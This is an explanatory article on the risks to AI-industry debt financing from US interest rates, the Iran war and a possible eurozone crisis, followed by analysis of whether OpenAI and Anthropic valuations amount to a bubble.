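Lenders could pull back from AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. According to Jin10, Roman named three: a further rise in US interest rates, an escalation of the war in the Middle East, and a financial crisis in the eurozone. In early November 2026 a rate rise looked the most likely, because investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate in December. Iran and the United States had not reached a peace deal, but hopes of one were pushing oil prices down. Investors were worried about France, but the eurozone was not in crisis. Any of these shocks would hurt specialist companies that borrow to build data centres much more than it would hurt the hyperscalers.

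### What higher rates do to a data centre

A rise in rates immediately makes new debt more expensive, though the extra cost is small at first. One extra percentage point of interest on the roughly $650 billion AI companies were on course to borrow in 2026 comes to $6.5 billion a year, less than 1% of the big technology companies' spending. If AI companies borrowed another $8 trillion, as Roman's total implies, the same increase would cost them $80 billion a year.

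How higher rates affect existing debt depends on the contract. Most corporate bonds pay a fixed rate, so the borrower's interest bill doesn't rise until it has to refinance. Most private credit has a floating rate, which follows the Fed's rate up within a few months.

An illustrative data centre has $8 billion of debt at 6% and earns $700 million a year in operating income (rent minus running costs). Interest takes $480 million a year, so its interest cover, the ratio of operating income to interest, is 1.46. The debt then falls due and the owner has to refinance at 8%.

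| Illustrative case | Operating income | Interest | Interest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at 6% | $700 million | $480 million | 1.46 |
| Refinanced at 8% | $700 million | $640 million | 1.09 |
| Refinanced at 8%, income down 10% | $630 million | $640 million | 0.98 |

At an interest rate of 6%, income could fall by 31% before it failed to cover the interest, but at 8% it could fall by only 9%. The higher rate is plausible, since investors were already asking as much as 7.2% on some investment-grade US data-centre bonds in October.

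The owner may also be unable to borrow the full $8 billion again. Suppose buyers of data centres used to accept a yearly income of 7% of the purchase price. That made this one worth $10 billion, and the loan was 80% of its value. Once government bonds pay more, buyers want 8%, and the same rent supports a price of only $8.75 billion. A new lender who sticks to 80% will offer $7 billion, so the owner has to find the other $1 billion in cash.

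The owners lose first, as in any indebted company. They stop receiving dividends, then must either put in more money or give up the building. If the project has a second loan that ranks behind the main one, the lenders of that second loan lose next.

Several things make that less likely. If Microsoft has signed a 15-year lease at a fixed rent, it has to keep paying whether or not it needs the computers, so a 10% fall in income is improbable. Loan contracts often stop payments to the owners when interest cover drops below a set level, so cash builds up for the lenders. A fixed interest rate protects the project from rate rises until the debt falls due. But if the rent is fixed too, the owner can't pass higher interest on to the tenant after that. And if the lease ends before the loan, the lenders depend on someone else wanting the building.

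A hyperscaler has far more room to absorb higher rates. One that earns $100 billion a year before interest and owes $100 billion at 5% has interest cover of 20. If it had to refinance all of that debt at 7%, cover would still be about 14. It can also slow its building programme and rely on income from its other businesses for a while. A specialist such as CoreWeave has a junk rating and a few very large customers, and it may need its next loan to finish buildings it has already started. Those customers include hyperscalers, which can fill their own data centres first when money is tight and let their leases elsewhere expire.

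Higher rates also push down share prices, because investors value a company by what its future earnings are worth today. An investor who wants a return of 7% a year would pay $51 today for $100 earned ten years from now. An investor who wants 9% would pay $42. The value of $100 earned next year hardly changes. AI companies expect much of their profit to come late, so their shares tend to fall further than most. They then raise less money from each new share just as loans become more expensive.

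### US rates in early November

The Fed raised its rate in September for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, although President Trump was demanding cuts. On 28 October it left the rate unchanged, with two officials voting for another rise, Rugaber reported for the Associated Press in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (2026). Prices had risen 3.6% over the year to September, well above the Fed's 2% target, and market prices implied about a 70% chance of a December increase (EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026)).

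The Fed's rate applies to very short loans. AI companies that sell ten-year bonds care more about the yield on ten-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries. That yield rose from 5.29% on 30 September to a 24-year high in early October, then fell to 4.94% by 30 October. In the week of the summit it was about 4.9%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.90%, Erasing the Autumn Spike* (2026).

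Yields fell partly because trouble in AI shares led investors to sell them and buy Treasuries for safety (MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026)). This gives AI borrowers some protection, because a scare about AI tends to raise the credit spread they pay but lower the Treasury yield it is added to.

That protection depends on inflation staying low. But by 12 November, after high inflation figures and signs of a stronger job market, the ten-year yield was back at 5.07%. Traders put the odds of two Fed rate increases by the end of January at nearly 70%, up from 11% a week earlier.

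AI spending contributed to the inflation. Rugaber named the rapid building of AI infrastructure, along with energy prices, as a pressure that higher rates would not easily curb. If the hyperscalers keep building whatever it costs to borrow, the Fed has to slow the rest of the economy more to bring inflation down, and smaller AI companies pay the higher rates too.

### Would yields above 5% end the boom?

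Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International and founder of the investment firm Breakout Capital, thinks the bond market is the most likely thing to end the AI boom. In his *Financial Times* column *Why America's debt binge is starting to matter* (2026), he argued that the boom could derail if long-term interest rates rose decisively above 5%. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in October, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation as *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026).

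Sharma argues that a central bank raising rates was a common sign that past bubbles were about to end. This time bond investors may push rates up instead, because governments owe so much. The US government is running a deficit of more than 6% of GDP, which it must borrow from investors. If they demand a higher yield, long-term rates rise even if the Fed does nothing. Credit then gets scarcer, AI companies can no longer pay for their expansion, and their shares may plunge.

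Sharma also thinks the companies are weaker than they appear in their accounts. He expects leases and similar commitments that don't appear as debt to add about $3 trillion to what they owe over the next decade. Some of their revenue is also circular, because large technology companies invest in AI developers that spend the money on the investors' computing services. If credit became scarce, both the investment and the revenue would shrink.

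Sharma's argument about profits is less secure. It rests on the Kalecki–Levy equation, an accounting identity that splits a country's total profits into their sources. When a government spends more than it collects in tax, some of the extra money ends up as company profit. Sharma estimates that the deficit supports more than half of US corporate profits, so a bond sell-off that forced the government to cut back would reduce profits as well as make borrowing more expensive. But an accounting identity can't show how far profits would fall without the deficit, because households and companies would change their own saving and spending in response.

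Bill Gross, who co-founded Pimco and left it in 2014, warned that "higher yields over time will contract profit margins" (Ma, 2026, *Even 'Bond King' Bill Gross warns 'don't own bonds'*). He called the AI industry's debt boom a historical anomaly and advised against owning any bonds except one-year Treasury bills.

The AI boom survived a partial test of the 5% threshold in October 2026. The ten-year yield was above 5% at the end of September and still above it on 21 October, while the 30-year yield began and ended the month above 5.3%. Lenders were still making very large AI loans at the end of the month. In the week before the summit, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide the $63 billion for Anthropic's chips and networking equipment. Chip shares fell 7.2% on 30 October, but the ten-year yield had already slipped back below 5% by then, which suggests that investors had other worries,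 such as whether the spending would pay off.

Sharma could fairly answer that three weeks is too short. "Decisively" could mean a larger and longer rise, and higher yields affect companies with fixed-rate debt only when they refinance. But the prediction has no specified level or duration, so almost any outcome short of a long spell at 6% would fit it.

The effect of higher yields on AI companies also depends on why yields rise. Rebecca Patterson pointed out on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that strong economic growth is good for shares even though it is bad for bonds. If growth pushes yields up, AI companies will probably sell more too, but if the cause is inflation or doubts about government debt, they will pay more interest without the extra sales. The rise in November seems to have come partly from each.

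There is also some evidence that the wider economy could withstand higher rates. In a mid-October Bloomberg column, *War, rates and a global economy that won't break*, Moss (2026) wrote that the world economy had so far withstood both the war and higher borrowing costs. Sharma himself credits AI spending with much of that resilience, so it is reassuring only while the spending lasts.

A 5% yield therefore looks more likely to strain weaker developers than to end the boom. A sudden loss of confidence among lenders would do more damage. Patterson cited a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers named the hyperscalers' spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. If the average credit spread on AI-linked bonds rose from 1.15 percentage points to 3, new debt would cost nearly two points more even if Treasury yields didn't change.

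### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and far fewer ships have since passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil went through the strait in peacetime, according to EconoTimes' *Oil Rises After U.S. Strike Reports as Iran Peace Hopes Persist* (2026).

The war affects AI financing mainly through interest rates. When oil exports fall, fuel costs more, and so does nearly everything made with fuel or carried by lorry. Inflation rises, and the Fed raises its rate or delays cutting it. Investors ask for higher yields to cover expected inflation, so AI companies pay more on their next bond. The war has less effect through data centres' electricity costs, because American power stations burn very little oil and the tenant often pays for the power.

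This had already begun in the spring. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for April, the official who manages the Fed's market operations called the conflict a key factor in asset prices. Two-year and ten-year Treasury yields had risen a little, along with the compensation investors wanted for near-term inflation. Ma reported that by early October the ten-year yield had risen more than a percentage point since the war began. The government's deficit and strong growth probably account for some of that rise.

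A longer war could lead the Fed to raise rates or to cut them. According to a summary of the minutes of an earlier Fed meeting by Newsquawk, a market news service, many officials said that lasting high oil prices might justify raising rates, and most also said that a prolonged conflict could cause enough job losses to justify cutting them. The Fed's rate increase in September suggests that inflation had become the bigger concern. If an escalation caused a recession instead, AI companies might be able to borrow at lower rates, but their customers would have less to spend.

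The news from the Gulf was changing by the hour on the day Roman spoke. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, had finished October at about $113 a barrel, its highest in six months. Traders feared the fighting would worsen after the US midterm elections on 3 November, and attacks on tankers had increased, according to MarineLink's *Oil Prices Tumble Nearly 4% as US-Iran Peace Hopes Grow* (2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had reportedly urged Trump to attack Iran straight after the vote (Euronews' *Oil falls on Hormuz deal hopes* (2026)).

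Then talks in Qatar raised hopes of a settlement, and Brent fell 7.6% to $104.77 on Monday 2 November. Early on Tuesday in Asia, reports reached the oil market that American forces had struck Iran's Qeshm Island, in the strait. This was about an hour before the first news flash on Roman's remarks. Brent rose slightly, then resumed its fall, to around $103 by the afternoon in London.

A deal still looked some way off. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said on the Tuesday that the strait would reopen only if Washington met seven conditions. According to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Continues Downward As Peace Hopes Defy Iran's Refusal To Budge* (2026), they included an end to the US blockade, the withdrawal of American forces and compensation for war damage, and Washington had already rejected most of them.

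The oil supply was improving even without a deal. World production reached 105.4 million barrels a day in October, 5.3 million more than in August, and exceeded demand for the first time since the war started. Stocks rose by 52 million barrels over the month. The International Energy Agency, the source of these figures, expected a surplus for the fourth quarter as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Part of the improvement came from people using less oil because it was so expensive. Diesel was still short, and governments were releasing emergency stocks of it.

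Borrowing did not get cheaper in the fortnight after the summit, even though oil did. Brent fell from about $113 at the end of October to about $93 on 12 November, while the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.94% to 5.07%. The inflation figures published in November still reflected October's high oil prices. Peace with Iran would probably reduce AI borrowers' interest costs eventually, but that might take months.

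The war could also cut off some of the money from Gulf governments, which have become important investors in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. High oil prices do little for countries that can't ship their oil. Saudi Arabia can send some of its crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, and its exports rose in October despite attacks on its energy sites by Yemen's Houthis, an armed group allied with Iran. Qatar's gas tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

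A Gulf government that loses export income may have to draw on its investment fund to pay for its budget, leaving the fund less for new deals abroad. Much of the Gulf money buys shares rather than debt. Lenders are more willing to lend when shareholders' money will absorb losses first, so a developer that loses a Gulf investor may also lose the loans that depended on that investment.

### A crisis in the eurozone

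A eurozone crisis would probably start with investors doubting that a government could control its debts. They would sell its bonds, which would raise the yield and make the government pay more to refinance. That would make the doubts more reasonable and lead to more selling. This happened to Greece in 2010, and soon after to Ireland and Portugal. Unlike the United States or Britain, these countries could not print the currency they owed.

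Banks spread the trouble because they own a lot of government bonds. An illustrative bank might have €1,000 billion of assets, including €100 billion of French government bonds, and €60 billion of shareholders' capital. If the bonds lose 10% of their value and the bank has to recognise the loss, its capital drops to €50 billion. To get capital back to 6% of its assets without raising new money, it has to shed about €157 billion of loans and investments, nearly 16 times its loss on the bonds.

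Banks in that position often cut foreign lending first. French banks sold off dollar loans in 2011, after American money-market funds became reluctant to lend to them. A European bank that now lends to data-centre projects in Texas or Virginia might do the same. Insurers that need cash usually sell what they can sell quickly. Bonds from a company like Alphabet are much easier to sell than private loans, so the bonds of even the safest AI borrowers could fall in price.

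The market for new euro bonds might also shut for a few weeks as buyers waited to see how bad things would get. Alphabet could postpone a sale or borrow in dollars, but a developer with a half-finished building and contractors to pay can't wait as easily.

Some of the money leaving weaker countries would go into US and German government bonds and push their yields down, so strong AI companies might borrow at about the same rate as before or slightly less. If Treasury yields fell by half a percentage point, a hyperscaler whose credit spread widened by 0.4 points would pay 0.1 points less. A junk-rated company whose spread widened by 4 points would pay 3.5 points more, if it could borrow at all.

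Treasuries may have become a less reliable refuge. Hedge funds own 8.5% of them, almost twice their share in 2023, and buy many of them with borrowed money. Joe Maher, an economist at Capital Economics, warned in August that these funds might have to sell Treasuries in a panic just as other investors wanted to buy (Ma). Treasuries still served as a refuge when technology shares fell in October 2026, but that was not a banking crisis.

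France caused the most concern, and investors were selling its government bonds in October. Its public debt had reached about 115% of yearly output in 2025, two of the big rating agencies had downgraded it that autumn, and a presidential election was due in the spring of 2027. More broadly, Moss judged that budgets in several advanced economies were nearly exhausted.

Most of Europe was also missing the AI boom, as Sharma noted, so it was paying more for energy without much of the growth that AI spending had brought to the United States and parts of Asia. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, also warned in October that high energy costs, tighter credit and the concentration of AI investment were producing sharply different results across countries (International Business Times' *AI Boom Meets War And Rising Debt* (2026)).

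This was still a long way from a crisis. Alphabet's bond sale during the summit showed that the euro bond market was open, at least to the strongest borrowers. Unlike in 2010, the European Central Bank also has a programme, set up in 2022, for buying a country's bonds when investors are selling them heavily. The country has to meet budget conditions, and investors might well test whether France would qualify.

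A worse war in the Gulf could also bring on higher interest rates and a eurozone crisis. Europe imports most of its oil and gas, so another jump in prices would weaken its public finances, and it would also push up inflation and interest rates in the United States. Treasury yields might then rise during a panic instead of falling, and even the hyperscalers would pay more to borrow. Bonds and shares fell together in 2022, when inflation was the main worry.

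## What would make AI valuations a bubble?

John Connaughton asked whether AI companies with very high valuations can earn returns to match. To justify the prices investors were paying in November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would each need yearly profits of between $80 billion and $225 billion by 2031. Neither company made a steady profit in 2026, though Anthropic came close and both grew very fast. Such prices are a gamble, but they are a bubble only if no plausible future earnings could justify them, and economists disagree about whether anyone can know that before prices fall.

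### Can anyone spot a bubble in advance?

The simplest definition of a bubble is a price that soared and then collapsed. Charles Kindleberger, who wrote a classic history of financial disasters, more or less defined it that way, according to *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, the transcript of a panel at the Milken Institute's May 2026 conference. The moderator, James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal*, called this definition a bit self-fulfilling. Nobody can apply it to AI until prices have collapsed, which is too late for an investor deciding whether to buy. The usual definition therefore compares prices with plausible future earnings.

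Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for research on asset prices, doubts that anyone can apply that definition reliably either. In his Nobel lecture he described a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and said research had found no reliable evidence that anyone can predict such falls. If investors could tell that a share was too expensive, they would sell it, and the price would drop straight away. A crash doesn't prove Fama wrong, because investors may have had good reasons for the high price before they received bad news.

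His argument works best where sceptics can bet against a company. They usually do this by short selling, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Sebastian Mallaby pointed out on the Milken panel that nobody can short a private company. Silicon Valley investors also have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, because they want invitations to the next deal. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, so its valuation came mostly from people who wanted to buy. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, but it had sold only about 5% of the company.

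Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, two other finance professors at Chicago, argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that high prices for a new technology can be sensible, because a company is worth more when investors are less sure how profitable it will be. This follows from the way growth compounds. If a company's profit is certain to grow by 30% a year, it will be 3.7 times as large after five years. If it is equally likely to grow by 10% or 50% a year, the average growth rate is still 30%, but profit will be either 1.6 or 7.6 times as large. The average of those is 4.6, which is 24% higher than for the certain company. Pástor and Veronesi calculated that the uncertainty needed to explain the Nasdaq's peak in 2000 was high but plausible.

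Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explained why prices might then fall even if investors had acted rationally. While few businesses use a new technology, its failure would hurt only its investors, who can spread that risk by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt nearly everything they own, so they want a higher return for taking the risk and pay less for the shares. The rise and fall look like a bubble on a chart, but investors could not have predicted the fall.

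Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market are consistent with either view. The shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they touched $124.17, 68% higher. Such swings could occur because investors know little about the company's eventual profits, as Pástor and Veronesi would expect, or because buyers are irrational.

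The uncertainty argument can also justify almost any price. In *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo to clients of the investment firm Oaktree, its co-founder Howard Marks (2025) gave the example of Etched, a start-up that raised $120 million to make AI chips. If the investors had bought the whole company for that sum, and it had one chance in a thousand of being worth $1 trillion, their stake would have an expected value of $1 billion, more than eight times what they paid. Marks called this "lottery-ticket thinking". He accepted the arithmetic, which venture capitalists use every day, but warned that the prospect of a trillion-dollar prize stops people from asking whether the odds are realistic. Nobody can check whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and at one in a hundred thousand the stake's expected value would be only $10 million.

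### Overbuilding and overpaying

Marks thinks the question "Is there a bubble in AI?" mixes up two possibilities. Companies may be spending too much on data centres and chips, or investors may be paying too much for the companies. He said he could not judge the spending, and mostly discussed the investors.

Overbuilding and overpricing can happen separately. If Microsoft builds twice as many data centres as its customers need, it wastes a lot of money, but a shareholder who bought at a modest multiple of earnings may still do fine. A developer could spend its money wisely and still be a bad investment for anyone who paid five times what it was worth. Roman's warning about financing is mostly about overbuilding, while Connaughton's question about returns is mostly about overpricing. In practice each makes the other worse, because a company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply and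 build more, and its building plans then encourage investors to expect more growth.

Marks would not say whether AI prices were a bubble, writing, "Bubbles are best identified in retrospect." But he wrote that transformative technologies had consistently led people to build too much and pay too much, and that AI would be the first exception if it did not. This is a reasonable starting assumption, although people may overlook transformative technologies that attracted sensible amounts of money and caused no trouble.

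He also listed the reasons believers gave for rejecting a comparison with the internet bubble. One was that, in December 2025, there was no craze for newly listed companies whose shares double in a day. That reason has since weakened. In 2026, SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November, the largest initial sum on record, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's shares did not double in a day, and they spent part of their second week below the offer price, but stock-market investors were now putting a great deal of money into AI companies that lacked steady profits.

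### Why "some bubbles" is the weaker claim

If Connaughton's remark is read as "some bubbles", it is true as long as a few companies are overpriced, and in an industry with hundreds of start-ups a few almost certainly are. Mackintosh gave the example of Allbirds, a maker of trainers whose shares rose sevenfold when it decided to move into AI. Anyone who claims that AI as a whole is a bubble has to show that investors are paying more for all the companies together than the industry could plausibly earn.

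A string of failures would not prove that AI valuations had been a bubble. Suppose ten AI developers are valued at $100 billion each, and investors know that in five years one will be worth $1.61 trillion and the rest nothing, but not which one. Someone who buys all ten for $1 trillion ends up with $1.61 trillion, a return of 10% a year. None of the companies was overpriced given what anyone knew at the start, even though nine of them collapsed.

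Now suppose each company's shareholders believe it has an even chance of winning, and so value the company at $500 billion. Each valuation might look defensible on its own, since every company has good engineers and a growing business. But the valuations add up to $5 trillion for a prize worth $1 trillion today. The whole industry is then in a bubble, and an investor who studies one company at a time could easily miss it.

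At the Milken conference, Mallaby took roughly the same position as Connaughton. He expected the value of specific companies to rise and then collapse, but didn't think there was an overall bubble, because he believed in the technology. Believing in the technology isn't enough to rule out a bubble, though. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst on the same panel, distinguished between a good technology, a good company and the right price.

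### What a $1 trillion valuation requires

Connaughton's test can be illustrated with an investor who buys at a $1 trillion valuation and wants to earn 10% a year for five years. If the company pays no dividends, it must be worth $1.61 trillion at the end ($1 trillion × 1.1⁵). The annual profit this requires depends on how many times earnings investors will pay in 2031. At 25 times, which would suit a company that is still growing well, the company needs to earn about $64 billion. At 15 times, a more normal multiple for a mature business, it needs about $107 billion.

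These figures are too low if the company keeps issuing shares, as AI developers do to pay staff and raise money. If the number of shares grows by 10% over the five years, the company has to be worth $1.77 trillion for the early investor to earn the same return. The profit needed at 25 times earnings rises to $71 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at more than $1 trillion. In October, OpenAI cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). It then reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The cut suggests that some investors pushed back on the price, even in a private market.

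Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and news reports put its value at about $1.5 trillion. On 3 December the shares were at $118.86 and the company's market value was $1.57 trillion, according to a news flash in a Chinese newspaper, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). The price had risen 43% but the valuation apparently only 5%, because the $1.5 trillion was "fully diluted", meaning that it included shares the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with share options. The $1.57 trillion evidently left these out. On the morning of 4 December the shares were trading at $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that price, Anthropic is worth about $2.1 trillion fully diluted.

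The table shows the same calculation for these valuations. The last column shows how fast revenue would have to grow from its third-quarter 2026 level if each company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as profit. The lower growth rate is for 25 times earnings and the higher is for 15 times.

| Valuation | Yearly profit needed at 25 times earnings | At 15 times earnings | Revenue growth needed, per year |
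|---|---|---|---|
| Example: $1 trillion | $64 billion | $107 billion | |
| OpenAI, November: $1.25 trillion | $81 billion | $134 billion | 52–68% |
| Anthropic, at listing: $1.5 trillion | $97 billion | $161 billion | 42–57% |
| Anthropic, 4 December: $2.1 trillion | $135 billion | $225 billion | 51–68% |

Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Apple made about $112 billion. At the December price, Anthropic would have to become more profitable than either company was that year, within five years.

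### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn now

Anthropic has to publish its accounts because it sells shares to the public. It had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The change came largely from $5 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

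Many headlines cited a far larger loss, the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of the year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that holders can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, even though it spent no money. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), noting that it had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But he wrote before the third-quarter loss came out, and even in the first half Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million.

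Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry than either loss. AP reported that Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within the next 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to cover next year's computing. It can pay for a while, since it had about $131 billion in hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the sale raised roughly $79 billion more.

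OpenAI publishes no accounts, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Dina reported. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Excluding it, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

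The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If Anthropic then pays part of that money to its partners, a 25% profit margin will be harder to reach.

Both companies were growing much faster in 2026 than the rates in the table, which look high for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. Anthropic's rose by 47% in a single quarter, down from 144% the quarter before, so its growth could slow a great deal more and still meet the table's yearly targets for a time. The profit margin is much harder to judge, because neither company has yet shown that it can keep a quarter of its revenue as profit. The evidence available in early December doesn't rule out a plausible future that justifies these prices, but AI developers would have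 to grow enormously and also become about as profitable as today's best software companies.

### Is this like 1999?

Cathie Wood, founder of the investment firm ARK Invest, gave the most optimistic case at the Milken conference. Wood managed money during the internet bubble and thinks it ended badly because the technologies were not ready and cost far too much. She says they are ready now and their costs are falling quickly. Her forecasts rely on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. She expects cheaper AI to attract more users, which would lower costs further and lift US economic growth to between 6% and 8% a year.

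She also said that investors behave differently today. In 1999 there was "not a care in the world", and shares in a company like Amazon could rise after it announced bigger losses. In 2026 people worried constantly about a bubble, which made her more comfortable. The fall in Meta's shares in October fits her description.

Parts of the comparison are weaker. Some people did worry in the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, wondered aloud about "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the peak, and Marks warned clients about internet shares at the start of 2000. Wood initially said that the Fed was cutting rates in 1999, but she accepted that it had begun to tighten after Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, replied that it had raised them repeatedly from 1999 to 2000. The Fed was raising rates again in the autumn of 2026, so the two periods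 are alike in this respect. Wood's funds also own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which gives her a financial reason to view their prices favourably, though it doesn't make her wrong.

Demand is better evidence against a bubble. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable long before anyone needed it. Evans said in May that AI was in the opposite position, with computing power sold out well in advance. He thought customers could probably fill twice as many data centres even if the models never improved. Anthropic's $5 billion purchase of short-term computing suggests the shortage lasted at least into the third quarter, because a company with enough capacity under contract would have had little reason to buy it.

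A shortage of computing benefits data centre owners, but it turned Anthropic's profit into a loss. The shortage may not last. Evans noted that the computing needed to answer a given question was halving every couple of months, so demand for data centres depends on whether people's use of AI grows faster than that. He did not think anybody could forecast the outcome.

The largest technology companies' valuations are easier to defend than the developers', because these companies already make large profits. Marks noted in 2025 that Microsoft's price-to-earnings ratio was about half what it had been at the height of the internet bubble, and Gil Luria made a similar argument in October 2026. Zoe Cruz, a former co-president of Morgan Stanley, disagreed about the market as a whole, telling the Milken panel that shares cost more than 35 times earnings, compared with a little over 30 before the crash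 of 1929. She was probably using a ten-year average of earnings, which makes shares look expensive when profits have just risen sharply. Luria's view is more accurate if the new profits last.

### How a useful technology can lose its investors money

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money because they paid too much. Suppose someone buys shares in a company at 100 times earnings, and its earnings triple over the next ten years. If investors then expect less growth and pay only 20 times earnings, the shares will have lost 40% of their value.

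The profits may also go to other companies. Evans began his career as a telecoms analyst around 2000, when investors expected mobile internet to change the world. It did, and data use has since grown many thousandfold. Mobile operators spent 15% to 20% of their revenue every year on the networks that carried that data. Yet Evans said most of their shares are still below their 2000 level. Operators sold much the same thing and customers could switch between them, so competition kept prices down. The large profits went to companies that ran services over the networks, such as Google and Facebook.

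Evans thinks AI developers could end up in the same position. Windows made Microsoft rich because software written for it would not run on anything else, but a business can usually switch AI models easily. Mallaby counted five Western developers and four or five Chinese ones selling similar products, and found it hard to see how any of them could raise prices. Wood agreed that programmers have no loyalty and use whichever model performs best. Dina cited Bloomberg reporting that OpenAI's third-quarter recovery came partly from aggressive price cuts. If price cuts continue, falling costs will mostly benefit users, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reach the revenue their valuations require without earning the profits.

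## Where did other leaders at the summit agree and disagree?

Most of the leaders who discussed AI at the summit thought it was important, needed more capital and would lose some investors money. They disagreed about how soon the profits would arrive, whether share prices already reflected too much optimism, and who would bear the losses. As Jin10 reported, asset managers sounded more worried than bankers, but the pattern is weak because there were so few speakers and several exceptions. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Xiao Yuanqi, a Chinese financial regulator, also warned that AI companies might absorb so much money that other businesses would find it harder to borrow.

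| Speaker | Organisation | Main point about AI | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny Johnson | Franklin Templeton, asset manager | Technology companies now need enormous amounts of capital | Chinese paraphrase |
| Jody Jonsson | Capital Group, asset manager | Adoption is not matching AI companies' expectations | Chinese paraphrase |
| Howard Marks | Oaktree, asset manager | AI is a crowded trade and doubts are growing | Chinese paraphrase |
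| Daniel Pinto | JPMorgan, bank | Bullish, but prices assume growth that is too steep | English quotes |
| Peng Zhao | Citadel Securities, trading firm | Nobody can know much about future revenue | English quotes |
| Ted Pick | Morgan Stanley, bank | Vast investment is reasonable but may squeeze other borrowers | Mostly Chinese reports |
| David Solomon | Goldman Sachs, bank | A technology supercycle, with losers along the way | English quotes |
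| Jon Gray | Blackstone, asset manager | Demand for computing is well ahead of supply | English quotes |
| Xiao Yuanqi | China's financial regulator | Economies can absorb bubbles, but money is too concentrated | English and Chinese quotes |

### What most of them accepted

Gray said demand for computing power was "running well ahead of supply", which gave him "a lot of comfort", AsiaOne reported. A data centre is a much safer investment when customers are already waiting for it. According to Jin10, Gray also thought some scepticism was healthy, but he warned that investors could underestimate how much AI would raise productivity.

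The shortage is good evidence of demand in 2026, but some of that demand depends on outside money. OpenAI spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so its investors were in effect paying for much of the computing it used. If they stopped paying, some of the demand that reassures Gray would disappear.

Solomon described a technology "supercycle", an unusually long and strong period of investment. He thought strong companies with "good stories" could still raise capital, but he said that "things will go wrong" and that some investors would pick badly and lose money. He recommended a diversified portfolio.

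That is harder than it sounds. Solomon said that ten companies accounted for 65% of the growth in the S&P 500's earnings, according to 财闻's *大摩：AI是自互联网以来科技进步之最* (2026), a Chinese summary of his session with Pick. The Taiwanese site Newtalk reported in *AI類股接連下挫、華爾街頻喊泡沫* (2026) that Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up about 21% of the index in October. An investor who buys an S&P 500 index fund to spread risk therefore still has about a fifth of the money in those three companies.

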